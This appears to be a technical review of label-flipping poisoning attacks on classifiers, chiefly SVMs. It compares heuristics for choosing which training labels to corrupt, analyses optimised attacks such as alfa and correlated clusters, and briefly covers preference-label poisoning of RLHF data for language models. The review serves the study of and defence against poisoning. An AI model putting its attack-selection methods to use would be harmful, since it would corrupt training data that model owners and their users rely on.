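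Reversing a prediction took roughly five to eight times as many removals as flips. The set sizes are estimates, and some of the sets would fail to reverse the prediction after retraining, but the gap is wide. A flip would be about twice as strong as a removal if it only removed the example and added an equal push from the wrong label. For confidently classified examples, the ratio can be far higher, as with the 0.018 and the 1 in logistic regression.

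*DIVINE* tests whether the effects of removing single points add up, using the difference in accuracy between groups of people rather than the loss. On law-school admissions data, the sum of the individual influence scores stayed close to the effect of removing the whole set, even for larger sets. On census data, the sum was accurate only for small sets. An attacker who can flip several per cent of the labels in a large dataset will usually change far more labels than those small sets contain.

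The influence formula doesn't apply directly to SVMs because the hinge loss has a corner at a margin of 1 and so no second derivative there. Xiao and colleagues instead let a label take any value between −1 and 1 and calculate how the SVM's solution responds to a tiny change in it. They retrain or update the SVM after each step because the calculation holds only while no example moves between three groups: reserve vectors, support vectors on the edge of the strip, and support vectors inside the strip or on the wrong side.

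For a reserve vector, the formulas give a response of exactly zero. Take the spam email at (6, 8), which has a score of 4. The SVM is trained to keep the label times the score at 1 or more, so an attacker could lower this label from 1 to 0.25 without changing the boundary. The email starts to affect the boundary only when its label falls below 0.25, and a full flip to −1 turns the boundary by 77 degrees. Someone who used this local estimate to find dangerous labels would rate the email's danger as zero. The estimate repeats the mistake in the support-vector argument because it describes a very small change to a label, while an attacker makes a large one.

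### Vulnerable predictions and influential examples

The other half of the case for boundary points, that predictions near the boundary need the fewest flips to change, is mostly sound. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, use a classifier in which the number of flips is easy to work out. It fits a linear function to labels of 0 and 1 by least squares, and its score for a new input is a weighted vote of the training labels:

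score = Σ aᵢ yᵢ, predicting class 1 if the score is at least ½

The vote weights aᵢ depend on the features of the new input and the training examples, not on any labels. Flipping label i therefore raises or lowers the score by exactly aᵢ, and the effects of several flips add exactly. Suppose a new input has a score of 0.62 and the most influential labels each have a weight of 0.05. Three flips can lower the score to 0.47 and reverse the prediction. If the score were 0.93, the attacker would need nine flips.

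A prediction is vulnerable when its score is close to ½, but that gap doesn't determine which training labels to flip. That depends on the vote weights, which a training example's own margin doesn't affect. In one of their attacks on handwritten digits, Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore ordered the training examples by distance from the test image, as a stand-in for influence, and ignored distance from the boundary. The two orders can agree when the target is itself near the boundary, because the training examples most like it are often near the boundary too. They differ when the target is deep inside its class, since the examples most like it are also far from the boundary.

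Confidence doesn't perfectly predict vulnerability, either. Yang and colleagues found some confident predictions that relabelling a few training examples would reverse. In their main example, on hate speech, they measured confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, but the classification threshold for that dataset was 0.25, so some predictions that look confident on this scale must have been close to the threshold. On some other datasets, the number of flips needed to reverse a prediction was highly correlated with confidence.

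The ease of reversing single predictions can also lead people to overestimate an untargeted attack. Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier that tells dogs from fish, trained on 1,800 images, in which only the last layer learned from these labels. For more than 99% of the test images, they could reverse the prediction with at most 23 flips, or 1.3% of the labels. But they chose a new set of flips for each test image. An untargeted attacker has to choose one set that causes errors on many of the 600 test images, and the flips that reverse one prediction may have no effect on another or even make it harder to reverse.

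### Eleven votes in a cell

The harm from reversing a prediction also depends on how often the prediction was right. Suppose a classifier divides the inputs into cells, each with 11 training examples, and predicts the majority label in each cell. New inputs fall in every cell equally often, and their correct labels have the same proportions as the training labels there. The labels split 6–5 in cells on the boundary and 11–0 in cells far inside a class.

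In a 6–5 cell, flipping one majority label makes the vote 5–6 and reverses the prediction, so accuracy on new inputs there falls from 6/11 to 5/11. In an 11–0 cell, the first five flips change no predictions. The sixth makes the vote 5–6, and accuracy falls from 100% to zero.

| Flip budget | Accuracy lost by flipping one label in each of several 6–5 cells | Accuracy lost by putting every flip in one 11–0 cell |
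|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/11 of a cell | 0 |
| 5 | 5/11 of a cell | 0 |
| 6 | 6/11 of a cell | 1 whole cell |

With five flips, the attacker does better near the boundary, and with six the pure cell is the better target. Reversing a cell that takes k flips lowers its accuracy by (2k − 1)/11, which is 1/11 per flip for a 6–5 cell, 1.5/11 for a 7–4 cell and 1.83/11 for an 11–0 cell. The damage per flip never quite reaches 2/11, so an attacker who flips a share η of all the labels can raise the error by almost 2η. This matches a result from learning theory that Xiao and colleagues cite, which gives a lower bound of 2η on the test error under worst-case label noise.

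Reversing a prediction near the boundary reduces accuracy only slightly when the classes overlap there. If the labels in a region are nearly evenly split, no classifier can do much better than chance, so an attacker has little accuracy to remove. In a region where a share p of the inputs belongs to the predicted class, reversing the prediction lowers accuracy by 2p − 1. If the classes instead meet along a sharp line without overlapping, p stays close to 1 right up to the boundary. Errors near the boundary then reduce accuracy as much as errors anywhere else, which strengthens the case for targeting boundary points.

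The pure cell is the better target only if the attacker concentrates the flips in it. One flip in each of six 11–0 cells does no damage, while one flip in each of six 6–5 cells does damage equal to 6/11 of a cell. Furthest-first selection could easily scatter its flips across pure cells, because they all look equally safe. Scattered flips far from the boundary can still add up in a linear classifier, because every example affects the same few weights. But they may have hardly any effect beyond their own neighbourhoods in a classifier whose predictions depend mostly on nearby examples, such as an SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel.

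## What happened when nearest-first selection was tested

In 2011, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed one of the first label-flipping attacks on SVMs. The full search for the best labels to flip is too large to finish, so they used a heuristic that prefers examples the clean model classifies confidently over those near the decision boundary. Xiao and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original attack, justify this preference by arguing that reserve vectors tend to become support vectors once their labels are wrong.

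In the version that Xiao and colleagues print, the attacker computes a number for each training example and flips the lowest first:

v = α/C − 0.1 · s − 0.1 · q

Here α is the example's weight in the clean SVM, so α/C is 0 for a reserve vector and 1 for an example whose weight has reached the cap, C. The second term uses s, the example's margin divided by the largest margin in the training set. The third uses q, the same quantity measured against a randomly drawn boundary.

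In the six-email filter, both support vectors have α = 0.25. Without the random term, each has v = 0.225, while the spam email at (6, 8) has v = −0.1, the lowest of the six. The heuristic would therefore start with that email, whose flip turned the boundary by 77 degrees, and flip the support vectors last.

The random term groups the flips so that they push the two classes in opposite directions and turn the boundary. The attacker repeats the procedure with many random boundaries, retrains each time, and keeps the set of flips that turns the boundary furthest from the clean model's. The original 2011 version kept the set that raised the test error most. Because of this trial and error, the attack's success doesn't show how much of the damage comes from preferring distant points.

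### The 2012 comparison

In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared four ways of choosing which labels to flip: random selection, nearest-first selection, furthest-first selection, and an optimised attack called alfa, which looks for labels that do harm as a set. They likened nearest-first selection to a thoughtless labeller who gets the hard cases wrong, and furthest-first selection to a malicious one who mislabels the easy cases.

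The experiments used ten public datasets, with 100, 200 or 300 training points and 800 test points from each. Both sets were split evenly between the two classes, so guessing would give an error of 50%. The SVMs had either a linear or a Gaussian (RBF) kernel, with C kept at 1, and the results are averages over 60 repetitions. The measure for each rule was the percentage of training labels flipped by the time the test error reached 50%, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

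Ten datasets, two kernels and three sizes make 60 comparisons. The table shows five of them, and its last two rows average the published figures over all ten datasets.

| Dataset, kernel, training points | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a, linear, 200 | 43.7 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 29.8 |
| letter, linear, 200 | 40.2 | 82.6 | 17.1 | 18.6 |
| dna, linear, 100 | 43.4 | 47.6 | 50.7 | 47.8 |
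| a9a, Gaussian, 200 | 31.5 | 74.9 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| covtype, Gaussian, 100 | 2.5 | 13.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Ten-dataset average, linear, 200 | 41.6 | 70.8 | 27.5 | 27.3 |
| Ten-dataset average, Gaussian, 200 | 26.9 | 62.9 | 17.2 | 11.0 |

Nearest-first selection needed more flips than random selection in all 60 comparisons. It needed fewer flips than furthest-first selection only once, on dna with a linear kernel and 100 training points. Furthest-first selection needed fewer flips than random selection in 58 of the 60 comparisons. On a9a, a set of census records, the attacker had to flip about 87 of the 200 labels when choosing them at random, 144 when choosing the nearest first, and 54 when choosing the furthest first.

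In 51 comparisons, nearest-first selection required flipping more than half of the training labels. Random selection never did, because flipping half of the labels at random removes all their information about the classes. So an attacker who followed the common advice to flip the nearest points first usually needed more flips than it takes to make the labels useless by flipping at random.

The optimised attack needed fewer flips than furthest-first selection in all 30 comparisons with a Gaussian kernel. With a linear kernel, it needed fewer in only 16 of 30, the same number in two and more in 12. Against a linear SVM, sorting points by distance was therefore nearly as good as a much more elaborate search, provided the attacker flipped the furthest points first.

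### Why nearest-first selection did so badly

Xiao and colleagues attribute the result to the tolerance of soft-margin SVMs. If the boundary stays where it is after a flip, the hinge loss of an example with a margin m between 0 and 1 rises from 1 − m to 1 + m, an increase of 2m. For a margin above 1, the loss rises from 0 to 1 + m. A flip at a margin of 0.1 therefore adds 0.2 to the loss, and one at a margin of 4 adds 5. Twenty flips at a margin of 0.1 add 4 in total, so the SVM can tolerate them with little added loss.

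That can't be the whole explanation, because under the hinge loss, a flipped label near the boundary initially pushes twice as hard as a distant one. Nearest-first selection also takes points from both sides of the boundary, so many of their pushes cancel out. The 2012 experiments can't separate the two causes, because every run used the same C and none flipped the nearest points of only one class.

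A simple model of a linear SVM comes close to the averages in the table. In this model, the two classes lie on either side of a boundary, evenly spread over distances from zero to some maximum, and the attacker flips the same share of labels in each class. By symmetry, the boundary stays in place until the classifier reverses all its predictions. At reversal, the weight on distance is zero, so every example has a margin of zero and influences that weight in proportion to its distance from the boundary. The classifier therefore reverses when the wrongly labelled points account for more than half of the total distance.

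The nearest share p of the points accounts for only p² of the total distance, so nearest-first selection must flip √½, or about 71%, of the labels. Furthest-first selection needs the remaining 29%, and random selection needs half. With a linear kernel and 200 points, the measured averages were 70.8% for nearest-first, 27.5% for furthest-first and 41.6% for random selection. The near-exact match for nearest-first selection is partly luck, because the figures for single datasets ranged from 51.6% to 82.6%. Random selection needed fewer flips than the model predicts, probably because chance imbalances among the flips also tilt the boundary, an effect the model leaves out.

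The exception, dna, may be due to a shortage of data. The dataset has 124 features in the later paper by Xiao and colleagues. With only 100 training points, a linear SVM can fit almost any set of labels, and many points end up at the edge of the strip, all equally far from the boundary, so sorting them by distance makes little difference. With 300 points, the results followed the usual order, with 54.6% for nearest-first selection and 42.6% for furthest-first.

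### What the 50% yardstick hides

An error of 50% is an odd target for judging a real classifier. The owner of a spam filter would probably care about a rise in error from 3% to 6%, long before the filter became no better than a coin toss. The target also favours furthest-first selection. To get half of the test points wrong, an attacker must cause errors deep inside the classes, where nearest-first selection reaches the training points last. As in the example with 11 votes in each cell, the better choice can depend on the size of the budget.

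Xiao and colleagues also plotted the error on sets of 200 training points for each budget from 1 to 60 flips, or up to 30% of the labels. They report that the SVMs sometimes withstood random flips, while furthest-first selection and the optimised attack raised the error significantly. The optimised attack had its clearest advantage over furthest-first selection when the budget was small. Xiao and colleagues don't comment specifically on nearest-first selection in these curves.

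The figures for 50% error partly fill this gap. With 200 training points, furthest-first selection reached 50% error within the 60 flips in 17 of 20 combinations of dataset and kernel, random selection in five, and nearest-first selection in none. At best, nearest-first selection needed to flip 36.8% of the labels. But these counts cover only total failure and don't show how the rules compare when the attacker controls 1% or 2% of the labels.

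The authors also compared the rules on two artificial datasets with two features each, flipping 20 of 100 training labels with each rule. Nearest-first selection was again the least effective, and random flips hardly changed the error. The optimised attack raised the error of a Gaussian-kernel SVM from 3.2% to 32.4% on one dataset and from 5.1% to 40.8% on the other. This test is better evidence for smaller amounts of damage, although a fifth of all labels is still a large budget.

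At large budgets, furthest-first selection can also raise the error too far. On three datasets, it pushed the Gaussian-kernel SVM's error above 50%. The owner of a two-class classifier with an error of 60% can reduce it to 40% by reversing the classifier's answers, so above 50%, each further flip makes the model more useful to anyone who notices. Furthest-first selection goes too far because it ranks points by the clean model alone and ignores how the SVM will respond to the flips.

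### Small training sets and weak classifiers

Some of the lowest figures in the 2012 results, those for the Gaussian kernel, reflect how weak the classifier already was more than how strong the attack was. On covtype with 100 training points, two or three random flips were enough to bring this kernel's error to 50%, so the classifier can't have been working well beforehand.

The size of the training set also mattered for the Gaussian kernel. On covtype, nearest-first selection had to flip 13.2% of the labels with 100 training points, 55.8% with 200 and 71.2% with 300. Random selection needed 2.5% with 100 points and 11.6% with 300. With a linear kernel, the percentages stayed roughly stable. Xiao and colleagues explain that the Gaussian kernel spreads the examples thinly over a space with infinitely many dimensions, so one flip can change the boundary a lot. Adding training points fills some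 of that space. So the percentages for a Gaussian kernel on 100 points probably exaggerate the danger to a classifier trained on 100,000.

The ranking of the selection rules varied much less than the percentages. It held across datasets, kernels and sizes with very few exceptions, so it is the more useful finding for someone assessing an SVM. However, all the training and test sets were balanced. Malware and fraud datasets often have far more examples of one class than the other, so the nearest points might come mostly from one side of the boundary, and the effects of flipping them would then cancel out less.

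### Tuned SVMs in the follow-up

Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison in the follow-up, first published in 2015 and posted online in 2022. They used five datasets, four of them from the earlier ten, with 500 training points each. This time they chose C and the width of the Gaussian kernel by cross-validation, which means trying many settings and keeping those that do best on held-out data. Most people who train an SVM tune it in a similar way, so these classifiers are closer to those used in practice.

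With 20% of the labels flipped, the four optimised attacks in the study raised the error to almost 50%, while the three simple rules, including nearest-first selection, barely raised it to 30%. Furthest-first selection still worked fairly well against linear SVMs, but it was not very effective against SVMs with a Gaussian kernel. The authors conclude that flips far from the boundary may not generally affect non-linear SVMs.

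This partly contradicts the 2012 results, in which furthest-first selection beat random selection in every comparison with a Gaussian kernel. With 300 training points, it had raised the error to 50% by flipping 13.7% of the labels on acoustic and 16.4% on seismic, two datasets that both studies used. The tuning may explain the difference. A Gaussian-kernel SVM with suitable settings can fit a mislabelled point deep inside a class by enclosing it in a small separate region, without moving the rest of the boundary. A linear SVM can't isolate the error this way because it has only one boundary. The larger training sets may also have contributed to the difference.

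The optimised attacks still worked on the tuned Gaussian SVMs, so the kernel did not protect them. Distance from the decision boundary did not show which labels would do harm if flipped, whether the attacker started with the nearest points or the furthest. The case against nearest-first selection is therefore stronger than the case for furthest-first selection, which depends more on the type of SVM.

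The three simple rules have since become standard test attacks. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) used them, along with two optimised attacks, to test a defence for SVMs trained across several machines. Its main result is that the defence reduced error rates by 10% on average, which doesn't show how the rules rank against each other.

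### Furthest-first flips on six types of model

Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack*, extended furthest-first selection to other types of model besides SVMs and to data with more than two classes. Their attacker knows the training data but not the victim model's settings. The attacker trains a surrogate for each type of model, measures how far every example lies from the surrogate's decision boundaries, and mislabels the furthest ones. The poisoning budgets ranged from 5% to 25%.

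They tested six types of model on three datasets: IRIS (measurements of flowers from three species), MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits) and ISIC (603 images of skin lesions in four classes). The table shows how they measured distance for each type of model and some of the effects they report, mostly on IRIS.

| Model | What counted as "far" | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the closest training points | A large distance to a neighbour | IRIS accuracy down 22.81 points at 15% flips and 40.35 at 25% |
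| Gaussian naive Bayes, which fits a bell curve to each feature in each class | A measure based on class probabilities | IRIS accuracy down from 92.98% to 56.14% as flips rose to 25% |
| Decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions | Depth in the tree | IRIS accuracy down 12.28 points at 15% and 31.6 at 25% |
| Random forest, which averages many trees | Average depth over the trees | IRIS accuracy down 17.52 points at 15% |
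| SVM | Score | Not very sensitive |
| Small neural network | Score | Little effect, except for failure on IRIS at 15% |

The authors conclude that k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes suffer most and that trees and forests resist best. The IRIS figures are weak support for this ranking. They are consistent with a test set of only 57 flowers, where each misclassified flower lowers accuracy by 1.75 points. With 15% of labels flipped, k-nearest neighbours classified 13 fewer flowers correctly, and the forest classified 10 fewer.

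The abstract's figure for naive Bayes also looks wrong. It gives the decrease in accuracy as 56.07% with 15% flips, but the drop was 37 points, and 56.07% is almost exactly the accuracy that remained at the largest budget. The abstract of the journal version, *Outlier-oriented poisoning attack* (Paracha, Arshad and colleagues, 2025), repeats the figure.

"Furthest" also means something different for each model. In a decision tree, an example is deep if it takes many splits to classify, which often happens where the classes are mixed. Flipping the deepest examples may therefore be closer to nearest-first than furthest-first selection. For k-nearest neighbours, a large distance to a neighbour marks an isolated point, which could be close to a boundary or far from it. If trees resisted the attack, this may be because the attacker chose the wrong points for them.

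The results on MNIST are more reliable because the dataset is much larger. With 10% of the labels flipped, the accuracy of a model that used five neighbours fell by about one point, from 97.55% to 96.52%. With 25% flipped, it fell to 76.14%, while a model that used 15 neighbours still reached 87.52%. When more neighbours vote, more of them can be mislabelled before the majority changes, provided that the flipped labels aren't clustered.

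Paracha and colleagues also conclude that having more classes weakens the attack, because performance declined more steadily on MNIST, which has ten classes, than on IRIS, which has three. But MNIST also has several hundred times as many examples, and their experiments don't separate the two causes. A bigger problem is that they had no baseline in which labels were flipped by random or nearest-first selection. Their results therefore show that such flips can harm these models, but not that distance from the boundary made the flips more harmful.

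### Random flips and silhouette values

Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, tested label flipping on ten types of model, though on different data. They trained the models to sort 8,054 malicious Windows programs into seven families, and flipped 10% to 100% of the labels in each family at random.

Their SVM's accuracy hardly changed until they had flipped more than 60% of the labels, and it had dropped only slightly at 70%. Their model looks far more robust than the SVMs of 2012, which failed at about 42% random flips on average with a linear kernel and 200 points. Much of the difference comes from the number of classes. With seven classes, the right label stays the most common until random flips reach about 86%, compared with 50% for two classes.

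A small neural network was the most robust model overall, closely followed by the SVM. The random forest was the least robust, and its accuracy declined almost linearly up to 60% flips. Paracha and colleagues had found forests among the most resilient models. The datasets and settings differ too much to attribute this contradiction to the selection rule alone, but it is a reason not to call a model type robust to label flips without specifying which labels the attacker flips.

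Bhargava and Stamp also mention attacks that use silhouette values to choose which labels to flip. Taheri and colleagues proposed two defences against these attacks for deep-learning malware detectors. Such an attack could start with either the borderline examples or the typical ones.

A ranking by silhouette value can differ from a ranking by distance from the boundary at both the low and high ends. In the six-email filter, the spam at (6, 8) is the furthest from the boundary but has the second-lowest silhouette value, 0.54, because it is also far from the other spam. The legitimate email at (1, 0) has the highest value, 0.70, but is only the third furthest from the boundary. Evidence for or against nearest-first selection in an SVM therefore can't show whether a silhouette attack works, even one that starts with the low values.

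### When the classifier chooses what to label

In all of these experiments, the attacker could choose from a complete, labelled training set. In active learning, the training set is labelled gradually. The owner trains a first model on a few labelled examples, then requests labels only for the examples where that model is least certain. For an SVM, these are typically the points nearest the current boundary. After each new label or batch of labels, the owner retrains the model and chooses again.

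When an active learner chooses which points to label, an attacker among the labellers sees almost only borderline cases. The 2012 ranking may not apply here, because nearest-first selection failed in tests where many distant points kept their correct labels and held the boundary in place. An active learner might never request those labels. Both SVM papers mention active learning as an extension, but neither includes an experiment on it. Xiao and colleagues also point to crowdsourcing platforms, where annotators have various motives.

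Suppose a spam filter uses a single feature whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every email above 0.3 is spam. The owner can get only ten emails labelled. The learner asks about the email at 0.5 and uses the answer to rule out half of the range. It then asks about the middle of what remains, and so on. With ten correct answers, it places the boundary within 0.001 of the right value. The table shows what happens if the labeller gets one of the ten answers wrong.

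| Wrong answer | Position of the email | Learned boundary | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Third | 0.375 | 0.375 | 7.5% |
| Tenth | 0.2998 | 0.299 | Under 0.1% |

Each of these emails was the one the learner was least sure about when it asked for a label, yet the damage ranges from 20% to almost nothing. Apart from rounding, the error equals the distance between the mislabelled email and the correct boundary, so the flip closest to that boundary does the least harm. Flipping the answers to early questions is dangerous because the learner's first guess at the boundary is poor, and an email that looks borderline to the learner can be far from the correct boundary.

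This learner is unusually fragile because it treats every label as correct and never returns to a region it has ruled out. A learner that fits a soft-margin SVM to all its labels, or requests some labels at random, could recover from an early mistake. In active learning, how early a label was requested may predict the harm from a wrong answer better than the example's closeness to the current boundary does.

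## Choosing labels to flip as a set

Nearest-first and furthest-first selection rank examples by their distance from the clean model's boundary, but every flip can move the boundary. In the six-email filter, furthest-first selection flips the spam at (6, 8) first, and retraining then moves the boundary to 8 × links − 5 × exclamation marks = 19.5. The legitimate email at (0, 2) goes from fourth furthest from the boundary to furthest, and the email at (2, 2) goes from tied for nearest to second furthest. Xiao and colleagues therefore argued in 2012 that choosing flips by the current classifier alone is ineffective, and looked for labels that do harm when flipped together.

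### Why the best single flips may not make the best set

An attacker could retrain and rank the examples again after every flip, but this can still miss the best set. In the example with 11 votes in each cell, an attacker with six flips who always chooses the one that lowers accuracy most next would use them on six 6–5 cells. Putting all six in one 11–0 cell would do more damage, but the attacker never starts on it because the first five flips there change nothing. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) explains more generally that a step-by-step search never undoes an earlier choice. If one of those choices is missing from every best set of the final size, the search can't reach any of them.

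Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that scoring examples one at a time can fail even in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. They studied removing examples, not flipping their labels. If the data contain c identical copies of an example, removing all of them has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. Here h is the leverage of a single copy, a measure of how strongly its features let it pull the fit towards itself. With two copies and a leverage of 0.4, removing both has six times the effect of removing one, because a single remaining copy still holds the fit in place. Two removals can also cancel, so that removing both examples does less than removing one of them. Hu and colleagues found that rescoring the remaining examples after each removal partly solves the problem.

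Label flips don't interact like this in linear regression, because the features stay the same and the fitted weights are a fixed linear function of the labels. The effects of several flips on one prediction's score therefore add up exactly, as in the least-squares classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues. For classifiers with this property, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) finds the smallest set of flips that makes a rival class overtake the predicted one. Its method ranks the labels by how much flipping each one narrows the gap between the two scores, then flips them in that order, largest effect first, until the gap closes. No smaller set can work, because at each step the labels flipped so far have the largest total effect of any set of that size.

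Sorting is less useful when each flip has several effects at once. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) deals with labels that record which of two language-model answers a person preferred. Flipping one of these labels shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector, and the attacker needs a set of vectors whose sum is close to a target. The vector that is closest to the target by itself may not belong to the best set. An untargeted attacker has an even harder task, because it involves many predictions, each of which changes only when its score crosses zero.

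### The attacker's problem contains the learner's

For an SVM, the untargeted attack is one optimisation problem with another inside it:

choose labels z to maximise the test error of f_z,
where f_z minimises ½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − zᵢ f(xᵢ)),
and z differs from the correct labels y in at most L places

The attacker has to solve the learner's problem for each choice of z to tell how good it is. In 2012, Xiao and colleagues tried to find the best 20 labels to flip out of 300 by checking every combination, and stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, so a computer that could train and test a billion SVMs per second would need over 200 trillion years to check them all.

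Some exact methods avoid checking every set. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) treats certain neural networks as equivalent to SVMs and rewrites both levels of the problem as a single mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers can often rule out many sets at once, but their worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of labels. The published attacks therefore use methods that find a good set, which may not be the best.

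### alfa: wrong to the clean model, right to the altered one

The choice would be much easier if the attacker already knew which classifier the altered labels should produce. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, fix such a target in advance. The gain from flipping a label is then the target classifier's loss on the correct label minus its loss on the wrong one, and the gains of several flips add up. If all flips are equally risky, the attacker chooses those with the largest gains. If some are riskier than others, the attacker must find the set with the largest total gain within a limit on total risk. This is a knapsack problem, and a greedy method guarantees at least 39% of the best possible total gain.

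In one test, Mei and Zhu tried to reverse the weight of a single feature in classifiers trained on 699 breast-cancer cases. Their flips moved the weight towards its target much faster than random flips, and the other weights changed by at most 0.2. But they note that a high total gain doesn't guarantee that training will produce the target classifier.

The 2012 attack, alfa, doesn't need a target. It searches for altered labels that the clean SVM fits badly and a new SVM can fit well, so the new SVM's predictions must differ from the clean one's. Xiao and colleagues minimise the new SVM's training objective on the altered labels minus the clean SVM's objective on the same labels. Training the new SVM also minimises the first term, so the attacker's and learner's two-level problem becomes a single minimisation.

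alfa alternates between two steps. It trains an SVM on the current labels, and then it chooses the labels again with that SVM held fixed. In the second step, the benefit of flipping a label works out as

g(m) − g(m′), where g(m) = max(0, 1 + m) − max(0, 1 − m)

Here m is the example's margin under the clean SVM and m′ its margin under the new one, both measured with the correct label. The function g gives the extra hinge loss of the wrong label over the right one. Three invented examples show what this favours:

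| Example | Clean margin m | New margin m′ | Benefit of the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the clean boundary, now on the wrong side | 4 | −1 | 5 − (−2) = 7 |
| Near the clean boundary, now on the wrong side | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Far from the clean boundary, still on the right side | 4 | 3 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

Distance from the clean boundary matters, but a point near it that the new boundary has crossed is a better choice than a distant point that the new boundary hasn't reached. In the first round there is no new SVM, so alfa sets the new losses to zero and the benefit is g(m), which rises with the margin. alfa therefore starts as furthest-first selection, with the misclassified examples moved to the end, and the later rounds correct that choice. This may be why alfa hardly improved on furthest-first selection against linear SVMs.

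The attacker needs the whole training set, the kernel and the value of C, but no other data. alfa usually settled within five to ten rounds, and took about three seconds for 300 examples on the computers of 2012. (Falfa, a later attack, adapts the idea to neural networks.)

### Three more attacks on SVMs

The 2015 follow-up by Xiao and colleagues added three attacks and assumed the same full knowledge of the data and the SVM. The first, alfa-cr, uses the calculation of how an SVM responds to tiny changes in continuous labels. In each step, it moves all the labels slightly in the direction that raises the loss on the correctly labelled training data, then updates the SVM. At regular intervals, it fully flips the labels that have moved furthest, allowing one more flip each time until it reaches the maximum number of flips.

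Because that calculation gives zero for a reserve vector, alfa-cr's first steps can change only the labels of support vectors. It can change a distant example's label only after the boundary has moved enough to make that example a support vector. Alfa, in contrast, starts with distant examples. With a small C, though, most of the training set may be support vectors anyway.

The second attack, alfa-tilt, revises a heuristic by Biggio and colleagues. It tries many random boundaries and keeps the set of flips that turns the SVM's own boundary furthest. It measures the angle because, if the data are spread evenly around a point on the boundary, a turn of 18 degrees changes a tenth of the predictions and a turn of 90 degrees changes half. The printed formula maximises the cosine of the angle, which is largest when the boundary hasn't turned, so the formula presumably has the wrong sign. The angle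 ignores shifts, so a set of flips that moves the boundary deep into the spam region without turning it would score zero.

The third attack, called correlated clusters, starts from several randomly chosen single flips and grows each into a larger set. It tries random changes to the sets, retrains the SVM on each result, and counts the SVM's errors against the correct training labels. Throughout the search, it drops the sets that cause the fewest errors. When a set exceeds the budget, the attack undoes one flip, choosing the one that keeps the error count highest. It can therefore reverse an early bad choice, which a purely step-by-step search cannot do.

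Correlated clusters had the best results overall, but not in every test. In tests on artificial data with two features, each attack flipped 20 of 200 labels. Correlated clusters raised the error of a Gaussian-kernel SVM from 2.5% to 21.75% where the correct boundary was a parabola. alfa-cr and alfa-tilt did better than alfa where the correct boundary was straight, but not on the parabola. On real data, correlated clusters brought the Gaussian-kernel SVM's error to almost 50% on dna and seismic, while alfa and alfa-tilt achieved similar results on acoustic and ijcnn1 with far less computation.

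### Trying every remaining label

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed a simpler search. The attack flips one label, retrains the classifier, measures its loss on a separate validation set, and restores the label. After doing this for every label, it keeps the flip that raised the loss most and starts again with the remaining labels. The attacker must know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its loss function, and must have validation data from the same source.

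The attack accounts for how each flip changes the classifier, but it never undoes a flip, so it can fail in the way *Finding Most Influential Sets* describes. Using the loss instead of the number of errors reduces this risk. In an 11–0 cell, the first five flips cause no errors, but in many classifiers they would lower the confidence of correct predictions, which would raise the loss.

Paudice and colleagues tested this search on linear classifiers with the hinge loss, using 100 training examples from each of three datasets. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error rose by a factor of 2.8 on breast-cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten ones and sevens, and 4.5 on spam. The paper doesn't compare these increases with those from random or furthest-first flips, so they don't show how much the search contributed. It is also unclear which data guided the search, because each split had only one validation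 set, of 100 examples, and the paper says the attacker had no access to it.

### Choosing again in every round of training

The attack by El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi avoids retraining because it happens while the victim's model is training. Several workers send gradients to a server, which averages them and updates the model. The attacker controls the labels of some examples. In each round, it reads the current parameters and picks new flips.

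Let g be the gradient that the correct labels would give and g̃ the gradient with some labels flipped. After a small update of size η, the loss on the correctly labelled data changes by about

−η · (g · g̃)

The attacker therefore tries to make the inner product g · g̃ as small as possible, and negative if the budget allows. The parameters are fixed within a round, so each flip changes this number by a fixed amount and sorting gives the best set. With several classes, the benefit of flipping an example with features x and correct label y is

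max over classes c of (g_c · x) − g_y · x

where g_c is the part of the gradient that belongs to class c. The attacker assigns the class with the largest inner product and flips the examples with the largest positive benefits.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this is the best choice for a single round when the server averages the gradients. The proof doesn't cover a whole training run, where a flip that does less harm now might make later ones more effective. Finding the best sequence would require predicting the entire course of training, so they solve the one-round problem instead.

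In the paper's experiments, the chosen flips did substantially more damage than the same number of random ones. An earlier version reports that flipping 5% of the labels reduced test accuracy by 10–19% on ten-class image tasks, averaged over six runs. The attack also worked when the server used the median of the gradients instead of the average or left out extreme values, two common protections against bad gradients. Against these protections, it was nearly as effective as a well-known attack in which the attacker sends the server made-up gradients.

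### What the extra computation buys

The table compares the computation needed to choose which 100 of 500 labels to flip, when there are over 10¹⁰⁷ possible sets. The numbers of retrainings follow from the published algorithms, except for alfa, where the figure is the number of rounds it usually took on smaller datasets.

| Attack | Retrainings | Reported advantage over simple rules |
|---|---|---|
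| alfa | About 5–10 | Reached 50% error with 11% of labels against Gaussian-kernel SVMs (furthest-first 17%, random 27%); no real saving over furthest-first against linear SVMs |
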